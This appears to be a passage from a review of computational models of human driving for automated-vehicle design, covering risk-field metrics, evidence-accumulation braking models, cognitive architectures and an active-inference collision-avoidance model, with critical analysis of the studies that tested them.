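Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, tested the score in a real car. Eight male Nissan test drivers drove a Nissan Leaf around a test track for five laps and, on another day, sat at the wheel for twelve automated laps. The track had nine sectors with bends, one with a van parked just outside the lane, and two with right-angled intersections. During the automated laps, the drivers commented aloud and could take over at any time. The researchers counted a sector as risky if the driver expressed unease or took over.

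They took the highest DRF score in each sector, grouped the scores into bins and worked out the share of risky sectors in each bin. They then averaged the shares over the eight drivers and fitted an S-shaped curve. The curve accounted for 98% of the variation between bins in the bends (r² = 0.98) and 59% for the parked van. The intersections gave no clear result because the score never rose high there. Even when it was very low, five of the eight drivers complained or took over there.

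The 98% figure describes 14 averages, which summarise 855 passes through a sector, so it does not show how well the score predicts individual complaints. If drivers complained in half the sectors in a bin, for example, the curve could pass through that point even though the score predicted individual complaints in that bin no better than chance. For the van, a curve with four adjustable parameters was fitted to only eight averages. Many complaints were about closeness to the kerb, so measuring that distance alone might have worked nearly as well as the DRF in the bends.

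The study tested only the score. Kolekar and colleagues had planned to compare six ways of controlling the car, including two versions of the DRF controller, but the car could not follow the planned paths accurately enough. They therefore analysed the paths it actually took and drew no conclusions about the controllers.

The manual laps seem to offer some evidence about behaviour, but part of the agreement between the model and the drivers is built into the calculation. The researchers used the DRF to calculate the steering and slowing needed at each point, and compared this with what the drivers did. The average correlation was 0.69 for steering and 0.64 for speed. The steering figure is the risk with the wheel held straight minus the risk at the driver's actual steering angle, so it is zero by definition whenever the driver holds the wheel straight. The speed figure is likewise zero whenever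 the driver is at top speed. A real prediction of steering and speed would have to come from the road alone.

Rahmani and colleagues credit the DRF with capturing a finding that drivers overestimate the risk from vehicles on a collision course and underestimate it from vehicles in adjacent lanes. Neither the test-track experiment nor the experiment on which the field's shape is based could have shown this, because the obstacles in both were stationary.

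### Felt risk among moving vehicles

He et al. compared PCAD, their score for the difficulty of avoiding a collision, with the DRF, with a model in which hazards emit a field, and with a regression formula based on the gap and the other car's braking. They tested all four on two sets of ratings. The merging data came from a simulator in which people supervised a partly automated car while other vehicles merged ahead and braked hard. Participants rated each event from 0 to 10, giving 414 ratings across 18 kinds of event. The obstacle data were 2,496 ratings from the DRF's original experiment.

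In the table, r², adjusted for the number of parameters, measures how well each score matched the average rating for each kind of event. The error is the typical difference between a score and an individual rating, in points out of ten.

| Score | Merging: r² | Merging: error | Obstacles: r² | Obstacles: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAD | 0.90 | 2.25 | 0.90 | 2.27 |
| DRF | 0.67 | 2.58 | 0.90 | 2.17 |
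| Field emitted by hazards | 0.90 | 2.76 | 0.50 | 3.34 |
| Regression formula | 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.38 | 3.20 |

The DRF and the regression formula each did well on the data used to build it and worse on the other set, so the DRF's 0.90 on the obstacle data is not independent support. Its weaker result on merging would be expected, because its score ignores the other vehicle's speed and braking. PCAD did well on both sets, but its designers ran the comparison and refitted it for each set. They also calibrated the models on one set and tested them on the other, and report that PCAD still performed well.

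Removing PCAD's allowance for unexpected movements by either vehicle lowered its r² from 0.90 to 0.58 on merging and to 0.81 on obstacles. So people seem to respond to what another car might do as well as to what it is doing. The 2020 DRF left out this kind of uncertainty.

He and colleagues rescaled each participant's ratings and the model's scores to the same 0–10 range, which removes differences in how people use the scale. Even then, the best scores missed individual ratings by more than two points. A score can reflect which events people generally find frightening and still predict poorly how frightened one person is.

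Refitting also changed the DRF a great deal. Its look-ahead time was 1.2 seconds for merging and 8.1 seconds for obstacles, so at the speeds in the two experiments the field was about 33 m long for merging and 200 m long for obstacles. The parameter that should equal a quarter of the car's width implied a car 1.8 m wide for merging and 4.4 m wide for obstacles. These values are hard to interpret as properties of a driver.

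The DRF's driving tests also point to opposite changes in the look-ahead time. With a look-ahead of 3.5 seconds, the 2020 model kept headways that were too long, and a shorter look-ahead would help correct this. On the test track, where the look-ahead was 3 seconds, people slowed down earlier than the model predicted, and Kolekar and colleagues suggest a longer one. Adjusting the risk threshold as well might fit both results, but nobody has shown that one set of values works for real drivers across bends, obstacles and traffic.

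*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) describes a much larger test. In it, 2,164 people watched videos of 105 scripted motorway events, split into short clips, and rated the most dangerous moment in each clip, giving 141,628 ratings. The researchers used these ratings to reconstruct how felt risk rose and fell during each event, with response shapes taken from a simulator study in which 25 people had rated risk continuously. They then fitted the DRF, PCAD and a neural network to some of the events and tested them on the rest. The average error, again on a scale from 0 to 10, was 2.12 for the DRF, 1.62 for PCAD and 0.51 for the network.

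The gap between the network and the two formulas probably overstates the network's advantage. All three were compared with a reconstructed curve that rose smoothly and fell slowly, a shape that a flexible network can learn from examples. Some of the network's inputs were also averaged over five seconds, whereas the formulas' outputs often jumped or dropped at the wrong moment. The reconstruction matched continuous ratings well, with an average error of 0.29, but the researchers could check it on only nine events of one type. The test also left out bends and narrow lanes, where the DRF should do best, and the raters were watching videos, so they were in no danger.

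The study showed a weakness in earlier tests, which give each event a single number. Two clips had almost the same peak risk, 5.4 and 5.1. In the first, the car followed closely throughout and the average risk was also 5.4. In the second, the car ahead braked suddenly and the average was only 2.8. The test-track study used only the highest score in each sector, so its method would give these two experiences nearly the same score.

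The network also weighted cues differently as felt risk changed. Cues such as closing speed and braking had 58% of the influence on its output when felt risk was medium and rising, compared with 43% when it was steady. The raters may not have shifted their attention in the same way. But if people do, a formula that gives the cues fixed weights throughout an event will fit felt risk poorly either as it rises or as it falls.

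The evidence that risk scores track felt risk is fairly good for averages over many people, and it favours scores that include other vehicles' movements. The DRF has solid support only around stationary hazards.

### One driver's next few seconds

Jensen and colleagues tested predictions for individual drivers. Their model assigns each possible action a probability, which falls as the risk 1.2 seconds ahead and the effort of the action rise:

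```
probability of action ∝ exp( −risk − effort )
```

The risk grows as the vehicle moves away from the lane centre, gets closer to the next obstacle or departs from a target speed. The model outputs a set of probabilities, so it can produce many different drives from the same starting point, as a person would.

Six students drove one-handed on a simulated road at night, with no other traffic, and had to avoid four tyres lying in their lane. For each run, the researchers fitted the model to the drive past the first two tyres, then predicted the drive past the other two by simulating 100 paths. They compared the median path with the student's. The typical distance between the two paths was 0.76 m after 20 seconds and never more than 2.4 m at any time they checked.

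The path error for this 20-second prediction excludes timing errors, because the researchers measured the distance to the nearest part of the student's path, not to where the student was at that moment. The average speed error was 1.3 m/s after 10 seconds and 2.5 m/s after 20 seconds. A steady error of 1.3 m/s would put the predicted car 26 m ahead or behind after 20 seconds without changing the path error. A model that followed the lane centre might also have scored well, since a car 1.8 m wide in a 3 m lane can stray only 0.6 m from the centre before it crosses a line.

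Jensen and colleagues suspect that speed depends on things other than risk, such as the driver's confidence. The students were told to keep to 45 mph, but the fitted weight on that target was close to zero. The model's limit of 1 m/s² on acceleration and braking may have contributed. The test also excluded two of the 19 runs because the driver had hit an obstacle, so it doesn't show how well the model matches drives with collisions, which matter most for safety.

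Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A risk-based driver behaviour model*, try to capture differences between drivers with two thresholds, time headway and time to line crossing, instead of a field. Time to line crossing is how long the car would take to reach the edge of its lane at its present speed and heading. Every tenth of a second, the model plans the next five seconds to balance risk, comfort and progress, and it counts risk only when the car crosses one of the thresholds.

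They fitted the thresholds to two people who each drove the same simulated manoeuvre ten times, following a car for nine seconds and then changing lanes. Both had a headway threshold of 1.6 seconds, but their line-crossing thresholds were 1.6 and 2.4 seconds. If each is driving at 10 m/s in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, in a 1.6 m wide car that points 3 degrees off course, the car will cross the line in about 1.9 seconds, so only the second driver corrects.

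The first driver turned more sharply when changing lanes in both the real and the simulated drives. The approach is a sensible way to represent personal style, but the evidence for it is slight. Yuan and colleagues show the match in plots without giving error figures, and they calibrated the thresholds on part of the same recordings. They also set the desired speeds and the start of the lane change by hand, so the model reproduced how a driver changes lanes but not the decision to do so.

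Recordings of real traffic contain far more drivers, but the way researchers use them can limit what they show. Ma and colleagues calibrate their field on recorded paths by assuming that drivers keep risk within acceptable limits, so the resulting field cannot be evidence for that assumption. *DRIFT* (2026) uses drone recordings to check whether drivers who change lanes move towards areas of lower calculated risk. Its field scored 89% on this measure, compared with 78% for *EDRF* and 82% for another field. Since people rarely steer towards a nearby car, a fairly crude field might also score well. The measure also includes only lane changes that drivers made, so it does not test whether a field can predict that a driver is about to change lanes.

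The case for using risk fields to predict an individual driver is therefore weak. The tests that fitted models to individual drivers involved eight people in simulators, and neither experiment required a driver to judge whether someone else would give way. An automated car pulling out in front of a bus must predict whether the bus driver will give way and when the bus will start to brake.

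## How do perceptual and cognitive models explain when a driver reacts?

Drivers respond sooner when the situation is more urgent, as Markkula, Engström and colleagues found in *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (2016). Safety researchers had long given drivers a fixed reaction time. In a much-cited review from 2000, Green put it at about 0.7 seconds when a driver fully expects to brake, 1.25 seconds for a common event such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise such as a car suddenly entering the lane. With a fixed time, we would predict that the bus in Mountain View would brake a set interval after Google's car pulled out, however urgent the situation was.

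One study examined recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes, most from SHRP2 and the rest from commercial fleets in the United States and Africa. In 142 events, the driver looked back at the road when the time to collision was five seconds or less. All but one of these drivers braked within a second, after 0.42 seconds on average. Another 122 drivers were already looking ahead when the time to collision fell to five seconds. Two thirds of them braked within a second after that point, 16% braked before it and 18% took longer.

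Brake lights explain little of this timing. In 59% of the events, the brake lights of the vehicle ahead were on the whole time, and in 7% they never came on. When they came on while the driver was watching, the driver usually braked more than a second later, sometimes five or six seconds later.

Recordings of crashes and near-crashes leave out drivers who reacted early enough to avoid an emergency, which could make late reactions look typical. To check for this bias, Markkula and colleagues used the pattern found in the recordings to predict average reaction times in four simulator studies, which included all drivers, however early they reacted. The predictions explained 73% of the variation in those averages. In every study, a car overtook and then braked unexpectedly, yet average reaction times ranged from one to three seconds, depending on speeds, gaps and how hard the car braked.

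### What the driver sees

As a driver closes in on a car, its image on the retina grows, which is called looming. A car of width w at a distance d covers an angle θ. If the gap closes at a speed v, the angle grows at a rate θ̇, in radians per second:

```
θ ≈ w / d
θ̇ ≈ w·v / d²
θ / θ̇ ≈ d / v = time to collision
```

Suppose the car ahead is 1.8 m wide and the closing speed is 10 m/s. At 80 m, its image is 0.0225 radians wide and grows at 0.0028 rad/s. At 40 m, the image is twice as wide but grows four times as fast, at 0.011 rad/s. Dividing size by growth rate gives 8 seconds at 80 m and 4 seconds at 40 m, which are the correct times to collision. The car's width cancels out, so the driver doesn't need to know its size, its distance or the closing speed. Like any time to collision that assumes a constant closing speed, the result is too long if the car ahead is braking.

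Researchers call this ratio tau and usually work with its inverse, which rises as the collision gets closer. The five-second boundary in the braking data is an inverse tau of 0.2 per second. Markkula and colleagues found that an expansion rate (θ̇) of 0.02 rad/s marked the boundary about equally well. But a modeller has to choose between the two thresholds, because for a car 1.8 m wide they coincide only at a closing speed of 3.6 m/s. At 10 m/s, inverse tau reaches 0.2 per second at a distance of 50 m, and the expansion rate reaches 0.02 rad/s two seconds later, at 30 m.

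### Threshold or accumulation

In the simplest model of braking, the driver brakes when inverse tau reaches a threshold, say 0.2. This gives roughly the right average, but it cannot explain why drivers watching the road differ so much from one another, or why those who look up late brake faster when the collision is closer.

Evidence accumulation offers an explanation for both. In this account, which comes from laboratory studies of decision-making, noisy evidence adds up over time and the driver acts when the total is large enough. Svärd, Markkula and colleagues (2021), in *Computational modeling of driver pre-crash brake response, with and without off-road glances*, use this equation:

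```
dA/dt = K·ε − M − C·A + noise
```

A is the accumulated evidence, and the driver brakes when it reaches 1. The error ε is the difference between the inverse tau the driver sees and the one they expected. K sets how strongly the driver responds to this error. M stands for all other evidence against braking, and C makes old evidence fade.

Take the same car, closing at 10 m/s, and a driver who expected no looming. Svärd and colleagues begin each event when looming becomes detectable, at 0.0036 rad/s, which here means a distance of 71 m. With K = 6.26, M = 0.35 and C = 0.25, their values for the largest dataset, and with the noise left out, the evidence builds up as follows:

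| Time | Distance | Inverse tau | Evidence A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 71 m | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 66 m | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 s | 61 m | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 s | 56 m | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 1.8 s | 53 m | 0.19 | 1.00 (braking starts) |

In this event, an inverse tau threshold of 0.2 would give almost the same result. The two models differ at a closing speed of 20 m/s. Looming then becomes detectable at 100 m, when inverse tau is already 0.2, so the driver in the threshold model brakes immediately. The driver in the accumulation model takes 1.1 seconds to brake, compared with 1.8 seconds in the slower approach.

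The noise accounts for differences between responses. Over 1.8 seconds, its standard deviation grows to nearly half the distance to the threshold, so some modelled drivers brake much earlier than the table shows and others much later. When looming is strong, the evidence reaches the threshold before much noise builds up, so response times vary less.

The equation can also represent expectations and drowsiness. Markkula and colleagues noticed that some of the drivers who braked very late were following a vehicle that had signalled to leave the motorway but then stopped in its lane. The indicator was evidence against braking, which corresponds to a larger M. A drowsy driver might have a smaller K. Halving K in the example delays braking from 1.8 to about 4.2 seconds, when the car is 28 m away.

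The same model describes how hard the driver brakes. The driver first presses the pedal in proportion to the error at that moment, then expects the looming to shrink. If it doesn't, a new error builds up and the driver presses harder. In an emergency this happens repeatedly, so deceleration rises faster in more urgent events, as it did in the recordings.

Other studies suggest that accumulation may well be closer to what drivers do than a threshold is, but may not be the most accurate way to predict braking. According to the review *Knowing When to Move* (2026), Xue and colleagues found in 2018 that accumulation models fitted brake response times better than looming thresholds did, but a statistical regression fitted them better still. An early accumulation model from 2014 braked too soon behind stationary vehicles.

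### Overtaking a cyclist

In *A comparison of computational driver models using naturalistic and test-track data*, Kovaceva, Bärgman and Dozza (2020) studied when drivers steer out to overtake a cyclist on a straight rural road. They used data from 43 overtaking manoeuvres in everyday driving in France and 83 on a Swedish test track, where people drove at about 70 km/h towards a dummy cyclist on a moving platform.

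The study compared a threshold model, an accumulator without noise and two models from control engineering. The proportional-integral (PI) model adds the current cue to the accumulated one, and the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) model also adds the cue's rate of change. Each model should output exactly 1 when the driver starts to steer. The table gives each model's average distance from 1 at that moment, for overtaking manoeuvres that had no oncoming car and were not used to fit the model.

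| Model | Test track, expansion rate | Test track, inverse tau | Road, inverse tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 54% | 26% | 44% |
| Accumulator | 45% | 25% | 22% |
| PI | 44% | 27% | 22% |
| PID | 35% | 27% | 21% |

The researchers tried expansion rate only on the test-track data, where inverse tau fitted better. On the road, the accumulator had half the error of the threshold model. Kovaceva and colleagues describe the fits to the test-track data as poorer, although the table shows this only for the three models that accumulate evidence, and by at most six points. None of the four models accounted for the test-track drivers who steered out early, when looming was still weak.

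These percentages measure error in the models' output, not in their timing. If the closing speed is constant, a noise-free accumulator that always starts at a time to collision of 10 seconds reaches its limit at a fixed time to collision, as a threshold model does. With the values fitted to the road data, both models reach their limits at about 1.4 seconds, but the accumulator's output is then rising only about half as fast as the threshold model's. Steering 0.6 seconds too early or too late therefore gives an error of roughly 22% for the accumulator and 42% for the threshold model, close to the figures in the table.

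The comparison of cues has a similar problem. Closing speed and the dummy's width hardly varied on the test track, so a threshold on either expansion rate or inverse tau means steering at a fixed distance. Under these conditions, expansion rate grows as the square of inverse tau, so the same timing error produces roughly twice the percentage error in expansion rate. The study is therefore weaker evidence for accumulation, and for inverse tau, than the percentages suggest.

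The fitted threshold corresponds to steering out 3.7 seconds before a collision on the test track and 1.4 seconds before one on the road. Kovaceva and colleagues suggest that the test-track drivers were being careful in front of the experimenters, or had learned from repetition what to expect, and that driving styles in France and Sweden may differ. The threshold model fitted on the test track had an error of 157% when applied to the road data.

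When there was an oncoming car, the accumulator had the largest test-track error of the four models, at 36%, compared with 22% for the threshold model and 14% for PI and PID. In the fitted accumulator, the oncoming car's looming still counted as evidence against steering out, as expected.

### Looking away

A driver who looks at a phone sees little of the looming of the car ahead. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a survey, cites naturalistic data in which single glances away from the road of more than two seconds raised the risk of a crash. US guidelines for in-car devices use the same two-second limit. Yet shorter glances led to most of the rear-end crashes in the SHRP2 data. Looming can explain this, because looking away for one second while the car ahead brakes hard can be more dangerous than looking away for three seconds while it stays at a steady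 distance.

Svärd and colleagues tested whether drivers gather evidence while looking away. They selected 13 crashes and 39 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which the driver mainly braked and was not obviously drowsy. They then removed the driver's braking from each recording and simulated the model's response 1,000 times. With all 52 events, the best version gave looming 31% of its normal weight while the driver looked away. Including this partial perception lowered the model's score from 569 to 509 on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better).

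Suppose the driver in the earlier example looks away throughout the approach and looks back three seconds before the collision. If the model accumulates no evidence while the driver looks away, braking starts 0.55 seconds after the driver looks back. If it includes looming at 31% weight during that time, and the total cannot fall below zero, the evidence has already reached about 0.25 when the driver looks back, and braking starts after 0.43 seconds. An experiment by Svärd, Bärgman and Victor also indicates that drivers use peripheral vision in this way, though drivers detected threats less often when the secondary task was far from the line of sight.

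In the 52 events, 74% of the simulated responses began within 0.6 seconds, or half a standard deviation, of the real driver's. If real brake times follow a bell curve, always guessing the average would be that close about 38% of the time, so the model clearly does better than a constant guess on timing. It did no better than a constant guess on how quickly braking built up, with only 37% of simulations falling within half a standard deviation. Svärd and colleagues had deliberately prioritised timing when fitting the model.

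In the 13 crashes alone, however, drivers who kept their eyes on the road seemed to respond far less to looming (K = 3.0) than those who had looked away (K = 18.6), perhaps because they were drowsy or expected something different. The difference nearly disappeared once the researchers added near-crashes. Thirteen crashes are too few to show whether the difference is real, and all the datasets used for fitting included them, so nobody has tested the model on crashes outside the fitting data.

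Researchers already use the accumulation model to create crashes for testing. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) combines it with a modified IDM, which controls ordinary following. The accumulation model takes over just before a crash and supplies the late reactions that the IDM lacks.

### Steering, workload and cognitive architectures

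To stay in lane, a driver has to correct the steering continuously. In a model from 2004, Salvucci and Gray assume that drivers watch a near and a far point on the road:

```
steering = k1·θ_far + k2·θ_near + k3·∫θ_near dt
```

The angles are the directions of the two points as seen from the car. If the car is half a metre off centre but parallel to the road, a near point 10 m ahead appears 2.9 degrees to one side and a far point 100 m ahead only 0.3 degrees. If the car points one degree off course, both points shift by one degree. The near point therefore gives most of the information about lane position, while the far point mainly shows heading. The integral keeps growing until the near point is straight ahead, so this modelled driver, unlike the DRF's, never settles off centre.

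Drivers cannot correct their steering while their mind is fully occupied with something else. In 2006, Salvucci modelled this limit by building a simulated driver in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture (a general simulation of the mind that researchers use to model particular tasks). ACT-R has modules for vision, memory and hand movements, connected by IF–THEN rules, and only one rule can fire at a time. The simulated driver cycles through controlling the car, monitoring the traffic and making decisions such as whether to change lane.

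If the driver also dials a phone number, the dialling rules compete with the driving rules, and steering corrections come less often. At 25 m/s, a car pointing one degree off course drifts 9 cm in 0.2 seconds and 44 cm in one second. The modelled driver therefore wanders more under a heavier workload, without a separate parameter for distraction. This also makes the approach useful for studying automation, and Oh, Yun and Myung used it in 2024 to predict mental workload when a driver takes over from an automated system.

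Salvucci's rule for following a car works in the same way:

```
change in acceleration = k1·Δthw + k2·(thw − thw_follow)·Δt
```

Here, thw is the time headway, thw_follow is the preferred headway, and Δthw is the change in headway since the driver last looked, Δt seconds ago. A driver who looks away for longer makes a later and usually larger correction. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) uses an adapted version of this model in a closed loop, where ACT-R's processing time adds a reaction delay. *Kinematics-dependent brake response in naturalistic rear-end emergencies emerges from cognitive behavior model* compares another cognitive model, driveBOT, with recorded emergency braking and reports that the dependence of drivers' braking on urgency emerges from the model.

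Writing the rules by hand takes a lot of expert work. *NL2CA* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a language model that turns interviews with drivers into logical statements and then into rules. Reinforcement learning raises the score of rules that lead to the decision a person made and lowers the score of those that don't. Deng and colleagues report that the resulting agents learned people's decision patterns from about 70 trials in three simulated situations: a car cutting in on a motorway, a pedestrian crossing during a right turn, and an obstructed lane change. They note that earlier ACT-R driver models often handled only one situation because they could not learn.

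### Whether to go, and who goes first

A driver waiting to turn left across traffic must accept a gap or wait for another. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022) model this decision as the accumulation of evidence towards one of two thresholds, one for going and one for waiting. Drivers were more likely to go when the gap was larger. They took longer to decide when it was larger in time, but not when it was larger in distance. A simple accumulator would predict faster decisions to go for large gaps, because the evidence for going is stronger. Thresholds that move closer together as time runs out could explain the difference, because a driver facing a short gap would then decide on less evidence.

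The left-turn model covers one person's decision, but at a crossing a driver and a pedestrian watch and influence each other. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, combined several psychological theories in one model of both people. They added the theories step by step to see which ones were needed to reproduce five behaviours observed in real traffic.

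| What people do | What the model needed |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians start crossing before a yielding car has stopped | Choosing the best action for the next half second |
| Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a yielding car | The same |
| Drivers brake harder than necessary, stopping well short to encourage a pedestrian to cross | Valuing the longer future, and expecting the pedestrian to respond |
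| Drivers speed up to show they will not yield | The same |
| Pedestrians hesitate in front of a car that is not yielding | Noisy perception, in a model that also reproduces the other four |

The third habit, extra braking, shows why a longer time horizon matters. Extra braking takes time and reduces the driver's comfort, but it also makes crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, who then clears the road sooner, so the driver can get going again. A driver model that looks only half a second ahead accounts for the lost time and comfort but not for this later benefit. Adding a theory of mind, meaning an estimate of what the pedestrian intends, did not help until the model also gave weight to later outcomes.

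Noise in perception explains the hesitation. A pedestrian is as likely to overestimate the car's arrival time as to underestimate it, but stepping out in front of a car that arrives sooner than expected is far worse than waiting for one that arrives later, so slowing down is the better choice on average. Adding noise directly to the pedestrian's preferences, instead of to what they see, made walking speed vary in both directions and did not make the pedestrian more cautious.

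In an experiment, 60 people made 7,200 decisions about crossing a virtual road. When a car was yielding, they tended to cross either early or when the car had almost stopped. The model reproduced this pattern only in versions that added both evidence accumulation and Bayesian perception, which combines noisy observations with prior expectations.

Markkula and colleagues then tested the model against a second experiment, in which 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian 1,280 times. The model predicted well how timing and a zebra crossing affected who went first, although its parameters had not been fitted to those encounters. However, the modelled drivers sped up less than real ones to claim priority, and with some parameter values a modelled driver or pedestrian stopped and never moved again. The researchers also accept that a different set of theories might explain the same behaviour.

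### Few parameters, one scenario

Theory-based models need much less data than models that learn everything from recordings. Svärd and colleagues' simpler versions have three to five free parameters, and 52 events were enough to fit them. Each parameter also has a meaning, so a developer can simulate a less responsive driver by lowering K.

Fitted parameter values don't always have a reliable psychological meaning. When Svärd and colleagues fitted one of their more complex model versions twice to the same 13 crashes, K was 2.7 the first time and 7.9 the second. The fits were almost equally good because a change in M or the noise can compensate for a change in K. The weight of looming during glances barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.67. A developer can therefore trust some parameters more than others, and should refit a model several times before interpreting its values psychologically.

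Most of these models have a bigger problem, which is that they cover a single scenario. The braking model needs a vehicle ahead in the same lane, the cyclist study covers one approach speed on straight roads, and the 2023 model covers one car and one pedestrian. None of them could predict what the bus driver in Mountain View would do. Merging has its own models, based on communication between drivers, and Waymo's NIEON benchmark extends response timing beyond looming to surprise in general. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) calls the existing models fragmented and proposes active inference, a general theory of perception and action, as a common basis.

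## Can one cognitive theory cover different kinds of conflict?

Models of braking can rely on looming because the hazard is straight ahead. Looming helps much less when an oncoming car drifts across the centre line or a car turns out of a side road. Schumann and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, therefore built a single model for all three conflicts, with the same parameter values in each.

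The model uses active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience that living things act to keep surprise low. What counts as surprising depends on the kind of creature. A fish, for example, expects to feel water around it, and a driver expects to make progress along the road without hitting anything. The theory uses one probability distribution for both what drivers expect and what they want, so a crash counts as surprising even if the driver can see it coming.

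### Comparing plans

A plan in this model is a sequence of accelerations and steering movements for the next six seconds. The modelled driver looks for the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G:

```
G = − Σ ( pragmatic value + epistemic value )
pragmatic value = E[ ln p(o) ]
epistemic value = H(o) − E[ H(o given s) ]
```

Here o is what the driver would observe at a given moment, s is the state of the traffic at that moment, and E is an average over the futures the driver considers possible. The distribution p(o) is high for observations the driver wants. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is certain. The sum covers 30 time steps of 0.2 seconds each.

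Pragmatic value measures how well a plan gives drivers what they want, which in this model is to keep to a chosen speed, stay in their lane, brake and steer gently, avoid collisions or at least make them less severe, and keep enough distance to cope if the other car suddenly brakes. With the published parameter values, the penalty for travelling Δv below the chosen speed is 2·Δv² per time step, and the penalty for driving in the oncoming lane is 1,000. If the car ahead stops, the penalty for waiting behind it is 200 per step for a driver who wants to do 10 m/s and 1,250 for one who wants to do 25 m/s. On these two penalties alone, the first driver should stop and the second should swerve.

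Epistemic value measures how much the driver would learn from a plan. Suppose a parked van hides part of the pavement, and the driver thinks there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is behind it. A plan that keeps the view blocked has an epistemic value of zero, because the driver would see the same thing whether or not a pedestrian is there. A plan that brings the hidden area into view has a value of 0.33, which is the entropy of a 10% chance. This value is tiny compared with a penalty of 1,000, but it can affect which plan the driver chooses when the plans are otherwise equally good.

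### One time step

At each step, the modelled driver first looks at the other car, judging its motion only from the size of its image and how fast that image grows, known as looming. The driver cannot detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 m wide, the driver therefore misses closing speeds below about 1.1 m/s at a distance of 30 m and below about 4.5 m/s at 60 m. As a result, a driver who is farther back takes longer to notice that the car ahead is braking.

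The model then simulates 75 possible futures for the other car. Random variation in the car's acceleration and steering spreads these futures out, and the model favours those in which the car follows the rules, for example by staying in its lane. Without this bias, the simulated driver would treat ordinary oncoming traffic as a serious threat. The model relaxes the bias once the other car starts breaking the rules.

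Next, the driver checks the current plan against these futures. Surprise is the difference between the plan's pragmatic value and the best value any plan could have. It adds up from step to step, as evidence does in the accumulation model of braking, until the total reaches a threshold. This takes nine steps (1.8 seconds) if the difference is 100,000 and three steps (0.6 seconds) if it is 400,000. Anything that lowers the current plan's pragmatic value adds to the same total, whichever direction it comes from, so the model needs no separate trigger for each kind of conflict.

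Below the threshold, the driver keeps the current plan and adds one more action at the end. At the threshold, the driver searches for a new plan. The search starts with 100 random plans, keeps the ten best and draws another 100 that resemble them. After ten rounds, the driver has compared 1,000 plans and may still have missed the best one. The model also allows 0.2 seconds for moving the foot from one pedal to the other.

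In one simulation, two cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 22.5 m apart, when the one in front braked hard.

| Time | Event | Delay since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | The car ahead starts to brake | |
| 1.4 s | The modelled driver perceives the braking | 0.6 s |
| 2.0 s | Surprise reaches the threshold and the driver chooses emergency braking | 0.6 s |
| 2.2 s | The driver's car starts to slow down | 0.2 s |

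The response time of 1.4 seconds is therefore the sum of three delays, of which only the last is fixed. In a second simulation, at 25 m/s with a time gap of one second, the driver perceived the braking after 0.2 seconds, planned to brake and steer around the car, and then replanned twice. A one-second gap at 25 m/s is 25 m, slightly more than in the first simulation, so the quicker perception must have a cause other than the smaller distance that Schumann and colleagues cite, perhaps random variation between runs.

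### Braking behind another car

The first test used 896 simulations, with 32 runs for each of 28 combinations of speed and gap. Schumann and colleagues compared the simulated response times with a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, and the simulated braking strength with recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, including those from SHRP2.

The model reproduced both main patterns. Drivers respond later when the gap is longer, and they brake harder when they start braking closer to the collision. For time gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, the model's response time stayed at about one second. The model collided only at the shortest gap, 0.5 seconds, for which the researchers had no human data.

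The modelled driver usually braked at low speeds and swerved, with or without braking, at high speeds. At 15 m/s the choice depended on the gap. Earlier studies of human drivers are broadly consistent with this pattern but are not detailed enough to check the model's figures, which remain predictions.

This test shows that the model can produce the right trends. It is weaker evidence than the number of simulations suggests, because the researchers compared the results with trend lines from many different studies and had tuned the model to match them.

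### An oncoming car crosses the line

The second test used a much closer comparison. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) put 64 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. After about 13 minutes of uneventful driving at 40 mph, an oncoming car steered into the driver's lane, on course for a collision 5.15 seconds later. Each driver met only one such car, so nobody could learn to expect it. Schumann and colleagues then ran their model 64 times in each of the three versions of the event.

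| Incursion | Path of the oncoming car | Drivers who avoided a collision | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | Crosses the lane to its far side | 19 of 21, by steering towards the centre of the road | Reliably avoided it in the same way |
| Medium | Heads for the middle of the lane | 3 of 22 | Collided in 82.3% of runs |
| Shallow | Stays near the centre line | 20 of 21, by steering towards the shoulder | Collided in 6.3% of runs |

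All three versions gave drivers the same amount of time, so lack of time cannot explain why nearly everyone crashed in the medium one. Johnson and colleagues attribute the crashes to uncertainty about where the oncoming car would go. In the steep and shallow versions, a gap opens on one side, but in the medium version the car might continue straight ahead or return to its own lane, and a driver who steers towards the centre would hit it if it returned. Three drivers avoided the oncoming car by steering towards the centre without braking, but two of them then ran off the road.

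Some earlier researchers called drivers irrational for steering the same way as the intruding car and crashing. Johnson and colleagues object that this judgement relies on hindsight, because the drivers did not know where the car would go. The objection matters for any benchmark based on human driving, because a competent driver may crash in a situation that looks easy to escape on a replay.

In the model, the same crash has two causes. The futures the driver imagines for the oncoming car cover most of the road, so no escape looks clearly better than braking. The bias towards rule-following also makes the driver expect the car to return to its lane. In one run, the modelled driver braked and steered slightly towards the shoulder, replanned three more times and still crashed.

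Overall, the model's median response times were close to the human ones, but the model did not reproduce the human pattern of steering earliest in the shallow incursion and latest in the steep one. In the shallow incursion, it typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Schumann and colleagues suggest that many drivers in the steep version braked first and steered only at the end, whereas the model relied more on steering. They have not explained this difference. A designer of automated vehicles could accept this error when predicting whether the other driver will avoid the crash, but not when predicting where the other car will be in the next second.

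### A car turns without giving way

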